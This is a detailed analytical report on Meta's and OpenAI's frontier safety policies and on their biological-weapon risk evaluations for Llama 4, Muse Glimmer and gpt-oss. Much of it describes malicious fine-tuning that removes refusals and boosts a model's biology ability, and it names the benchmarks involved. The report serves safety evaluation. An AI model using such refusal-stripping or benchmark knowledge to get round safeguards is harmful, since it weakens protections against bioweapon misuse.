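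The choice of baseline may matter more. According to the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of its members' biology thresholds, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of tools available in 2021, Anthropic uses online resources from 2023, and Meta and Amazon use whatever is available now. A fixed baseline keeps a model from looking harmless just because other models have also become more dangerous, although the Forum thinks it may be too rigid in the long run. Meta's baseline moves, so every later Llama is compared with resources that include Llama 3.1.

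### The 2026 version

On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced the policy with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new version makes it easier for a model to get a high risk rating and removes the unconditional instruction not to release such a model.

Meta now rates a model as high risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning that it would be a "material factor" rather than an indispensable one. A model is critical if continuing to develop it could contribute to that extent, or if deploying it could uniquely enable a scenario and safeguards cannot prevent this. The instruction for a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for a critical one from stopping development to "Develop with Mitigations". In both cases Meta must first show that safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. The change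 for high-risk models is smaller than it looks, because the earlier version also told Meta to add safeguards until the risk was moderate.

Under the new wording, the invented model that takes novices from 40% to 80% is plainly high risk, though Meta could still argue about whether a rise from 1% to 2% counts. The invented model that supplies the last missing step is at least high risk. Meta is less likely to overlook it because the first tests are now supposed to be sensitive and to lead to closer study once a model reaches a set score, even if it lacks some of the enabling capabilities.

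A model that only matches its rival is still hard to classify. It could be a material factor in an attack even if the attackers had an alternative, which suggests a rating of high risk. Meta also rewrote the "net new" condition, so that an outcome now qualifies if people could not achieve it without general-purpose AI, even if rival models already make it possible. But Meta kept its old definition of an uplift study, in which the comparison group can use existing AI models. If Meta relies on such a study, a model that is no more capable than its rival will again show no uplift.

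Meta also made changes to the biology section that its change log does not mention. CB 2 now includes chemical weapons. Under CB 1, Meta removed the scenario in which novices consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures, which was the closest to a test of practical laboratory skill. It added a scenario in which novices make an otherwise low-impact attack worse, and kept the one about succeeding at complex work.

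The most important addition for open-weight models is a commitment to estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities by training it further in the relevant field. This applies whenever Meta is considering publishing the model's weights. The 2025 version required testers to consider how someone might enhance a model, but did not require this kind of training. OpenAI had done something similar with gpt-oss eight months before Meta's second version. Meta also commits to testing its safeguards against attackers who can retrain the model, whereas for a hosted model it considers only those who can send it prompts.

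A model rated high-risk seems unlikely to pass such a test as an open release, because Meta's main safeguards for biology are refusals, which anyone able to retrain the model could remove. Meta gives an example of an acceptable result on BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses dangerous biological requests. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time in ordinary use and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of attacks. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may raise them for more capable models.

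The framework does not specify whether the 40% figure must still hold after an attacker has retrained the model. If it must, Meta could hardly ever publish the weights of a model rated high risk. If the figure applies only to the model as released, readers can infer little from it about what someone could do with a downloaded copy.

Meta also promises a preparedness report for each frontier release, whether hosted or open, with the test results, the methods, comparisons with human experts where available and the reasons for deploying the model. It will update the report if it later publishes the weights of a model it had only hosted. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk now assign the risk level, usually after tests on a version without safeguards. A similar report on Llama 3.1 might have shown which version of the model the teams used.

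Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, gave Meta a C- for its new safety framework and a D+ overall, up from a D six months earlier. Reviewers praised Meta's "strong threat modeling" but judged its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate, and said it was among the companies that had weakened their promises to pause. They also criticized Meta for not disclosing its thresholds. That is not quite right for hacking, where Meta requires harder tests once a model succeeds on 75% of simple challenges within ten attempts, but it is true for biology. Meta promises to compare models' performance with that of experts where it can, but it has published no score at which a model's biological ability would become too dangerous.

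## What biology testing did Meta report for Llama 4, and how did outsiders judge it?

Meta released its first Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, two months after publishing its framework. Its account of testing whether they could help with chemical and biological weapons is two sentences in the model card, the document that accompanies the downloadable files.

In that passage of *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, a card that covers both models, Meta wrote that it had applied "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to find out whether the models could "meaningfully increase the capabilities of malicious actors" who wanted to plan or mount an attack with these weapons. Meta added that it had done further red-teaming and had tested for violations of its content policies in this area. It published no score, no comparison with people or other models, and no risk level from its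 framework.

Meta also left out its conclusion on biological risk, although it gave one for hacking in the same part of the card. It said it had identified the abilities a cyberattack would require, tested Llama 4 and "peer models" for them, and found that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". It gave no scores for hacking either, but readers can at least see that Meta followed the steps of its framework and what it decided. For biology, readers can only infer the decision from the release itself, which doesn't help them check whether the release was justified. If Meta kept to its framework, it must have rated the models moderate, because it would have withheld them otherwise.

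In the card, Meta does not identify the experts who designed the evaluations or mention any outside tester. Meta says it consults specialists in critical risk areas early on, but the fields it lists for its red team are cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning, content integrity and languages, not biology or chemistry.

It is also unclear what Meta tested. Meta released Scout and Maverick each in two versions, before and after post-training, but the passage on weapons refers only to "Llama 4". For its tests of common uses, Meta combined the models with Llama Guard 3, a separate program that filters questions and answers. If it did the same in the weapons tests, the results would be of little use for judging a downloaded model, because the user can leave the filter out.

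The Llama 3 paper described the participants' task, their tools, how their work was marked and the overall result, though Meta withheld the number of teams and their scores. For Llama 4, Meta did not even state whether any people took part.

Even if the earlier study had shown convincingly that Llama 3.1 added nothing to an attacker's planning, Maverick would have needed its own test because it was much better at science. It scored 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard graduate-level science questions, compared with 49.0% for Llama 3.1 405B, according to the same card.

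### How outsiders graded the reporting

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared seven companies for its July 2025 safety index. In one of the sheets behind the index, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the institute judged companies on their level of detail and on whether they published numbers, compared those numbers with those of people or other models, and gave a rating under their own safety policies. For Meta, the institute wrote "Minimal details" and "No quantitative results".

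| Company and model | Biology and chemistry reporting | Numbers published | Pages on severe risks of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 Opus | High level of detail | Yes | 36 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Moderate | Yes | 16 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Moderate | Yes | 8 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Minimal | No | 1 |
| DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI | None | No | 0 |

Page counts are a crude measure, and these include pages on hacking and other risks as well as biology. Meta was still the only one of the seven companies that reported running biology tests but published no results from them.

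On another sheet, the Future of Life Institute listed trials that measure how much a model improves people's performance. It credited Anthropic with one trial and every other company, including Meta, with none. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

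The most likely explanation for Meta's "None" is that the institute counted only trials of the model it was assessing, Llama 4 Maverick. The sheet gives no counting rule to confirm this, but Meta's Llama 3 study had the same basic design, and OpenAI also got "None" despite having published its GPT-4 trial in January 2024. If the institute did count this way, the entry is correct, but it means only that Meta reported no such trial for Llama 4, not that it had never run one.

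Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, reached a similar view a month earlier. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) counted ten biology evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They described the evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 as "less comprehensive still". They were judging how much each company had reported, not how good the tests were.

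Grouping Llama 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro is generous to Meta, because Google had published scores on three public benchmarks. But Meta disclosed more than some other open-weight developers. As far as Ho and Berg knew, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had not said whether they had done any biology tests.

### Checking the card against a reporting standard

"Minimal details" is vague, but a reporting standard makes it possible to identify more exactly what is missing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It is a checklist of what a developer should disclose about a test for dangerous abilities, including the threat the test relates to, how the testers built and scored it, how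 they drew out the model's ability, the results, the baseline, and how the developer interpreted the findings.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a test's score doesn't show how rigorous the test was. The first version, by McCaslin and colleagues, deals mainly with chemical and biological benchmarks but includes preliminary guidance on uplift studies. It came out after Llama 4, so Meta cannot be blamed for not following it. However, most of its items are things a reader would expect to find in any scientific paper.

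| STREAM item | What the Llama 4 card contains | What a reader cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The threat that the test relates to | Malicious actors planning or carrying out attacks | Whether Meta had novices or trained scientists in mind |
| Results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out | Nothing | Whether any result would have stopped the release |
| Number and type of questions, and how they were scored | Nothing | Whether the tests measured knowledge, refusals or uplift |
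| Exact version tested and the safeguards active | "Llama 4" | Whether refusals or filters lowered the scores |
| Scores and their uncertainty | Nothing | How close the models came to any limit |
| A human baseline or another point of comparison | Nothing | Whether the models outscored experts or older models |
| A conclusion about risk, tied to the evidence | Nothing for biology or chemistry | Whether the evidence supports Meta's decision |

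Which version Meta tested, and with what safeguards, matters most for an open-weight model because users can remove its refusals. Meta published no score, and without those details readers could not have interpreted one.

Three of STREAM's authors have since applied it to model reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) covers the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. It does not cover Llama 4.

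### What Meta could reasonably have kept back

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. An example question about a real obstacle to making a weapon could show an attacker what specialists consider difficult, and a detailed marking scheme could show how to get past it. McCaslin and colleagues also warn of attention hazards, where publishing a result draws malicious users towards a dangerous ability. This risk is more serious for open-weight models. A company that reports its hosted model is unusually good at virology can tighten the filters when people start to abuse it, but a developer that has published the weights would be advertising an ability it can no longer control.

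Scores are less sensitive than they may seem, though, because anyone who has downloaded a model can run the public benchmarks on it. Leaving those results out of the model card mostly inconveniences readers who lack the hardware or time to do so. An attacker seems even less likely to benefit from knowing the number of questions, the version tested or the name of an outside reviewer.

Ho and Berg took much the same view of the industry as a whole. They accepted that some secrecy is justified, but noted that developers often leave out harmless details too, such as the range of possible scores on a test. They also pointed out that developers have a reason to test or report too little, since a worrying result would mean extra safety work.

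McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when details really are dangerous, the developer should give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body in its report. Meta could have done this for Llama 4 without revealing anything about the questions. It could also have stated just its conclusion, as it did for hacking, without involving an outside body.

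### Llama 4's scores, a year later

In April 2026, Meta published some of the missing numbers in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the hosted model that runs Meta's AI assistant. Meta used Llama 4 Maverick as one of the comparison models, so the report includes Maverick's results on several biology tests.

The most informative of these is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Its creators wrote the questions to depend on tacit knowledge and to be hard to answer by searching the internet. Maverick scored 26.1%. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields, a figure Ho and Berg quote from the test's creators.

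As a rule-out evaluation, the VCT therefore did not clear Llama 4, but the result is far from showing that the model was dangerous. The four-point lead is narrow, the questions are still proxies, and Meta removed refused questions before calculating the scores, so the 26.1% covers only the questions Maverick answered. Maverick also scored zero on three of five harder tasks that required models to use computational biology software. The VCT was new in 2025, so Meta may not have had it before the release. But readers of the Llama 4 card would have wanted to see a result like this and Meta's explanation for releasing the model anyway.

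Meta's reporting on Muse Spark was far better than its reporting on Llama 4. Meta named its outside consultants (Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio) and used a helpful-only version of the model for tests where refusals would have distorted the results. It concluded that without safeguards the model was high risk for chemical and biological weapons, partly because its scores on biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting were "substantially above human expert baselines". Safeguards on the hosted service, including refusals and user monitoring, lowered the rating to moderate.

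With Faculty, Meta also built 44 tasks based on the obstacles that would stop a real attacker. On the 16 biological ones, Muse Spark scored 50% and the strongest of three unnamed open-weight models scored 56%. Meta cautioned that experts disagreed about how to design and grade such tasks, and that the models had no tools, so the results were a lower bound. The list of chemical and biological evaluations includes no study with human participants, whereas for Llama 3 Meta had tested how people performed when using the model.

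### Muse Glimmer

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a high-end home computer. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, describes it in *Muse Glimmer* (2026) as Meta's first open-weight release since Llama 4. The model scored 35 on the company's index of general ability, compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick. Meta made it by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger model, in this case Muse Spark.

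The model card in Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* contains most of what the Llama 4 card lacked. Meta rated the model "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological risk and published six scores beside those of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, open-weight models of about the same size, and Kimi K3, a much larger one. The table below shows the five biology tests, with earlier results for Maverick and Muse Spark added. MBCT, which covers molecular biology, and HPCT, which covers work with dangerous human pathogens, are companions to the VCT. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge that could be misused, and ProtocolQA tests whether models can find errors planted in laboratory protocols.

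| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 41.2% | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| VCT | 26.1% | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% | 49.7% |
| HPCT | 44.9% | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 55.7% |
| WMDP-Bio | 85.9% | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| ProtocolQA | 64.7% | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% | 87.3% |

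Meta based its argument on marginal risk. It said Glimmer was roughly level with models of its size and weaker than larger ones that anyone could already download, and so was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". The scores support the comparison, since Kimi K3 scored higher than Glimmer on every test. Readers can now check the premises of Meta's argument, which they could not do for Llama 4.

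Meta's card for Glimmer compares the model only with other models, although its 37.0% on the VCT is well above the virologists' 22.1%. When Muse Spark beat experts on similar tests, Meta treated the result as a reason for concern. Meta did not base either rating on these tests alone. It also ran Glimmer on tasks about the obstacles real attackers face and rated it moderate or lower there too, but the card gives no scores for those tasks.

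Meta assessed Glimmer "as a matter of prudence". It does not consider the model "Frontier AI" under the 2026 framework because Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta promised preparedness reports, with comparisons to human experts where available, only for frontier releases. If being weaker than the company's best hosted model is enough to take a model outside the framework, Meta could keep releasing the weights of its second-best models without publishing such reports, even if each model is more capable than the last, as Glimmer was compared with Llama 4.

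Refusals are a smaller problem for these scores than they might have been. The Glimmer card refers readers to the Muse Spark report for its methods, and in that report Meta excluded refused questions when calculating scores. In the earlier hypothetical test of 100 questions, this would change the score from a misleading 30% to 60%. Excluding refusals works less well if the questions a model refuses are also the ones it would find hardest or easiest.

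Leaving out refusals does not show what the model could do if someone trained it to be more dangerous. Meta explicitly excluded malicious fine-tuning for Muse Spark because users would not have the weights. It did so again in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a version of the hosted model that reasons for longer. That reason does not apply to Glimmer, which Meta released under a licence that lets anyone retrain it. Yet the card mentions neither a helpful-only version nor one trained to be better at biology, though OpenAI had reported testing both for gpt-oss a year earlier.

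## How did OpenAI test what a malicious user could make of gpt-oss?

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained a private copy of the larger model to comply with dangerous requests and to be as good at biology as they could make it. They compared the copy with human experts and with o3, a model that OpenAI ran only on its own servers. The copy beat the expert score on long written questions about biological threats, but did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach High capability, its threshold for meaningful help to novices, even after this training.

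### Why OpenAI modified the model first

OpenAI had argued for this kind of test in a comment to NTIA, a US government agency, and quoted the comment in the gpt-oss model card. Businesses value open weights partly because they can train a model further to expand what it can do, but an attacker can do the same. OpenAI therefore thought a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including further training.

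According to Wallace and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who ran the study, earlier open-weight developers had not tested what a malicious user could make of their models. The researchers said these developers had estimated the possible harm from a release by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts, and cited Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. Refusal rates describe only the version that the developer released. The criticism is slightly unfair to Meta, which also ran an uplift study, though possibly with a model that still refused unsafe prompts.

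Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had published a safety report on ChatGPT Agent, a hosted model that it was treating as High capability in biology. It therefore needed to know whether someone could bring gpt-oss up to the same level with further training.

OpenAI began by testing gpt-oss-120b in its ordinary form. The model fell short of the company's indicative thresholds for High capability in all three areas that the Preparedness Framework covers: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could train it to reach High capability in biology or hacking. (Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because they thought the model was too far from the threshold for a little extra training to matter.)

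OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. To assess this marginal risk, it compared gpt-oss with models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Whether an attacker could reach High capability is closer to a question of absolute risk. OpenAI judges it against a fixed 2021 baseline, so a rival's release can't make gpt-oss look safer.

### A skilled attacker with a large budget

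Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and hardware, the ability to collect specialist data, and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars. The attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could do substantial further training on a model that someone else had released.

Leaving out attackers who could build their own gpt-oss makes sense, because they would gain little from downloading OpenAI's. The attacker in the study differs from them in more than money. The main training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, which a seven-figure budget could cover. The attacker would still lack the expertise and data, and the money for the many experiments that come before a successful run.

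The attacker who modifies the model is also far more skilled than the novices in OpenAI's definition of High capability. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training material probably required more expertise than a novice would have. The test still fits that definition if a skilled group modifies the model and passes it on to novices. The group doesn't have to intend harm, because the same biological skills have peaceful uses and a team that trains gpt-oss for ordinary science could make it more dangerous by accident.

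OpenAI used its most effective training methods, the ones behind its reasoning models, to simulate this attacker. Few attackers are likely to have methods as good, so in this respect the test was harsher than the scenario it represented.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

The first of malicious fine-tuning's two aims was to stop the model from refusing requests. Many open-weight models already have "uncensored" versions that anyone can download, so developers should expect the same for their own models. Once Wallace and colleagues had nearly eliminated refusals, they kept that version for comparison and tested it separately.

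The second aim was to make the model better at biology. Wallace and colleagues trained it to use a web browser better, because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk. They also trained it on specialist material. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments), so they added training in that skill.

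Even after the extra practice, the model did worse than experts at finding faults. This is better evidence that an attacker would find the weakness hard to fix than a low score without practice would have been, but it is not proof, since other practice material might have worked better.

Testing three versions also helps to show how much of a low score is due to refusals rather than a lack of ability. If the released model scored 0% on a set of questions, the version without refusals 30%, and the fully trained version 36%, only the last six points would come from the new training and tools. An attacker who could not carry out the second stage would still get most of the benefit.

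OpenAI did not release the modified models. Wallace and colleagues described the training only in outline, and judged that the value of openness outweighed the small amount of help the outline might give an attacker.

### What the biology tests measured

OpenAI ran four main tests of its own for the study, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from new biotechnology, helped run four more.

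| Test | What the questions cover | Form of answer | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Sensitive information about creating a biological threat | Long written answers | About 20% for experts |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | Multiple choice | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answer |
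| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Serious errors in published laboratory protocols | Short written answers | 42% for the median expert, with a second figure of 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Subtle errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Short written answers | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile |
| SecureBio's four benchmarks | Virology, molecular biology, human pathogens and rare specialist knowledge | Multiple choice and written answers | 22% for the average expert on the virology test |

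The **long-form questions** deal most directly with weapons. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. They cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, and each has a detailed marking guide. A version of OpenAI's o1-preview model marks the answers. OpenAI compared its marks with a biosecurity expert's and adjusted the marking guide and the automatic marker in response.

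This was the only one of OpenAI's four tests on which the released gpt-oss refused a substantial share of the questions. The others are mostly harmless proxies, so refusals affected their scores much less. Wallace and colleagues call the expert score of 20% approximate and do not say how many experts it is based on. Such a low score suggests that the questions cover more than any one specialist knows. A model could beat that score by knowing a little about many subjects without matching a specialist in any of them.

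**The tacit knowledge test** also covers all five stages and came from work with Gryphon Scientific. Some answers are so obscure that a person might have to track down a paper's author or know someone in the field. Others would be familiar only to people who had tried the procedure themselves. OpenAI never published the questions, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. But the questions are multiple choice, which makes them easier than real problems in the lab because the right answer is among the options. A model can also get some questions right by eliminating implausible options.

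The two human scores for this test differ because a group's most common answer can be right much more often than its individual members are. Suppose three experts answer nine questions and each gets a different three wrong. Each expert scores 67%, but two of the three are right on every question, so the most common answer scores 100%. Every model OpenAI tested scored between the two human figures, so each did better than most individual experts but worse than the experts together.

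**ProtocolQA** began as a multiple-choice test from FutureHouse, a research organisation. OpenAI took 108 of its questions and removed the options, so the model has to write its own answer. Each question describes a common published protocol containing a serious error, and what happened when someone followed it. The model has to explain how to fix the procedure, and a version of GPT-4o marks the answers. This change of format probably explains why OpenAI's scores are so much lower than the ProtocolQA scores on Meta's card for Muse Glimmer.

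For the human comparison, OpenAI gave the questions to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%. OpenAI also reports a score of 54%, but its two documents describe it differently. The model card calls it the "consensus expert baseline", which would be the score of the group's shared answers, while Wallace and colleagues call it the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

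The 80th percentile seems more likely, because experts who write short answers in their own words do not produce an obvious "most common answer", and OpenAI used the 80th percentile for its other short-answer test. The confusion did not affect the outcome, because every model scored below even the median of 42%. It would matter a lot if a later model scored 56%, since readers could not tell whether it had outperformed one good scientist or the combined judgement of 19.

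Because ProtocolQA uses published protocols, a model with a browser might look up an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI blocked the sites where it expected this. It also used an automatic check for cheating and had people review whatever the check flagged.

OpenAI created **TroubleshootingBench** to avoid this problem. Scientists with doctorates wrote protocols that they had used themselves and that couldn't be found online. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps. For each protocol they wrote three questions, each introducing a realistic mistake in carrying out a step and describing the resulting failure. They submitted more than 100 protocols, and OpenAI kept 52 after a review by other experts.

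Twelve other experts then answered one question from each of the 52 protocols, and OpenAI gave the models the same 52 questions. It used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. Even strong experts, working only from a written description, fixed little more than a third of the faults. With only 12 people, the threshold falls close to the third-best score, so a different dozen experts could have moved it by several points. Of OpenAI's four tests, this one is probably the closest to the problems people face in a laboratory.

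**SecureBio's four tests** are the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), its two companions on molecular biology and human pathogens, and World-class Biology, which has 70 questions about knowledge that few experts possess. Some VCT questions include photographs, which gpt-oss cannot read, so OpenAI gave every model only the 101 questions that need no images. The average expert score of 22% comes from the original set, and experts might score differently on the text-only questions.

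### How gpt-oss did before and after the training

The largest change was on the long-form questions, where the model went from about 0% to above the expert score. Wallace and colleagues report substantial improvements on many biology benchmarks, and attribute most of them to removing refusals and using the browser. Their hacking results support this explanation. The extra training made little difference on the hacking tests, where the original gpt-oss never refused and browsing rarely helped.

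| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with experts | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Above the expert score | Below |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Above the 80th-percentile expert, below the experts' most common answer | One point above, according to Wallace and colleagues |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Below the median expert | Below |
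| TroubleshootingBench | Below the 80th-percentile expert | Below |

The one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge is too small to mean much. Wallace and colleagues warn that some of their confidence intervals are several points wide, and in the model card OpenAI reports that o3 had the highest score on the same test. The results probably differ because the researchers tested a copy saved near the end of training, while the model card covers the version OpenAI released. The researchers caution that the two sets of numbers are not exactly comparable.

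Wallace and colleagues also tried to raise the tacit knowledge score by having the model answer each question many times and taking its most common answer. This did not help, although the same method had given the human experts a higher score than nearly all of them achieved alone. Experts can correct one another because they know different things, whereas one model's repeated answers all come from the same training, so they probably tend to contain the same mistakes.

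On SecureBio's four benchmarks, the modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average. SecureBio also ran a wider assessment, in which its specialists questioned the model by hand and gave it multi-step tasks. They found that the modified gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers.

The comparison with o3 is useful because OpenAI had already decided that o3 was below High capability. In the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3. If the tests measure the right abilities and the earlier decision about o3 was correct, a weaker model should also be below the threshold. If that decision was wrong, OpenAI would have repeated the mistake with gpt-oss, which, unlike o3, it could not withdraw after release.

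The modified gpt-oss scored below experts on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, where it had to work out and describe a fault in its own words. The model card also includes an older virology test, with 350 questions about experiments that had gone wrong. Every model, including the modified gpt-oss, beat the average human score of 40% on this test, but it is multiple choice, so a model only has to recognise the right explanation.

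Another reason OpenAI gave for expecting the model to be of limited use in a laboratory is that it can read only text. Someone whose experiment has failed may need help interpreting a photograph or the view through a microscope. This does limit the model, but it is a weak safeguard because a user could describe what they see or ask another model to do it.

### From the scores to the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, "even with robust fine-tuning" that used the company's best training methods. The conclusion does not cover the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI did not train in the same way. This is reasonable because gpt-oss-20b is less capable.

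Wallace and colleagues describe the decision as a holistic process that considers threat models, available safeguards and other evidence as well as test scores, and they stress that their paper does not make the final determination. They also received suggestions from outside experts for improving the tests, according to METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed the method. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", which the company has not published.

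The modified model beat the expert score on the long-form questions and most experts on tacit knowledge, so neither test could rule out High capability. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench could, so their results probably counted most. One outside reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it as a required part of the assessment, arguing that it provided a safety signal the other tests did not and that removing it would leave a major gap.

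The human scores on both protocol tests, however, come from experts, while High capability is about novices. If novices working alone could fix 5% of the faults in a test, a model 35% and experts 42%, the model would fall short of the experts, but novices who followed its advice might fix seven times as many faults as before. OpenAI did not publish scores for novices, either alone or with the model, so its results cannot show how large this effect would be.

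In OpenAI's favour, a long project can go wrong at many steps, and fixing a third of the faults may not be enough. If the model in this example had to solve three unrelated problems, with one attempt at each, it would solve all three about 4% of the time. Someone who could ask again and test each suggestion would do better, though every failed attempt would use up time and materials. The protocol scores are decent evidence that gpt-oss could not replace an expert adviser, but weaker evidence that it could not give a novice any meaningful help.

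In the paper's original abstract, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The study was therefore part of the case for publishing the weights, along with the finding that similar open-weight models were already available. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they instead wrote that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited. The new wording presents the study as an estimate of marginal risk and no longer mentions its part in the decision.

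OpenAI later relied on the study when it released the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which are versions of gpt-oss trained to classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI had used no additional biology or hacking data to train them, so it decided that its earlier worst-case estimate applied to them too. This inference is sensible as long as the original estimate was high enough, because the new models would give an attacker no more biological knowledge to start from than gpt-oss would.

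## Did the gpt-oss tests establish a worst case?

Wallace and colleagues called their study an estimate of "worst-case" risk, and OpenAI relied on it when it released gpt-oss. They did not present their reasoning as a formal argument, but it amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

- The extra training drew out nearly all the biological ability that an attacker could get from gpt-oss.
- The tests cover the steps that matter in making a biological weapon.
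- o3, the hosted model that OpenAI used for comparison, is below High capability.
- The modified gpt-oss does no better than o3.
- Therefore gpt-oss is below High capability, even after an attacker has modified it.

If one of the premises is false, gpt-oss might still be below High, but the tests would not have shown that it is. The evidence is stronger for the comparison between gpt-oss and o3 than for the claim about the training or for o3's own rating.

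### Could an attacker have drawn out more?

Wallace and colleagues give three reasons why they may have underestimated the model. Their training set was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. They gave the model simple tools, such as a web browser, although other researchers had improved hacking results with software that tracks progress and divides a task among several copies of a model. They also did not add back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data, many of them about hazardous biology. They think many harmful abilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning, so those documents might have helped in a way their training could not.

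Wallace and colleagues did have some evidence about missing data. Besides filtering gpt-oss's original training data, OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It had not done this for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. The researchers removed the refusals from both models and expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but the two scored about the same. They inferred that an attacker might not gain much quickly by putting biology text back. This is decent evidence about ordinary biology text but weaker evidence about the filtered documents, because the researchers do not say whether o4-mini was trained on them. If neither model was, comparing the two models could not show what the documents would add.

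Results from ChatGPT Agent, a hosted model from the same family as o3, give reason to worry that the simple tools used in the gpt-oss tests understated the risk. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), SecureBio found that Agent did better than o3 on tasks that benefited a lot from finding and analysing several sources, and roughly as well on other tasks. On ten questions from the World-class Biology test, Agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates the gap, and the two models differ in more than their tools. Still, Agent's advantage was in searching and combining sources, and an attacker could try to build better software to help gpt-oss do the same.

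OpenAI tried more ways of raising the scores in hacking than in biology. None of the hacking methods added more than four percentage points. In biology, it reported only one, an unsuccessful attempt to raise scores by using the model's most common answer. An outside reviewer recommended that on all its tests, OpenAI let the model make several attempts and keep the best one. OpenAI declined because it had tried this on some tests and expected little from rerunning the rest. It may have been right, but the hacking results are an imperfect guide to biology, where browsing had helped much more.

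The worst case also depends on the attacker's resources. METR, one of the outside reviewers, notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider anyone with more resources than the attacker in the study. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. The study's estimate covers such retraining only up to the budget and expertise that Wallace and colleagues assumed.

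The study probably gives a good estimate of what a capable group could do with gpt-oss soon after its release, but not an upper limit. OpenAI had a release to prepare and asked its reviewers to suggest only changes it could make within 14 working days, while an attacker has no such deadline.

### Do the tests cover the steps that matter?

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-oss could have effects in areas they did not measure. The two protocol tests probably influenced the conclusion most, so it depends heavily on attackers needing troubleshooting skills and having no other way to get them.

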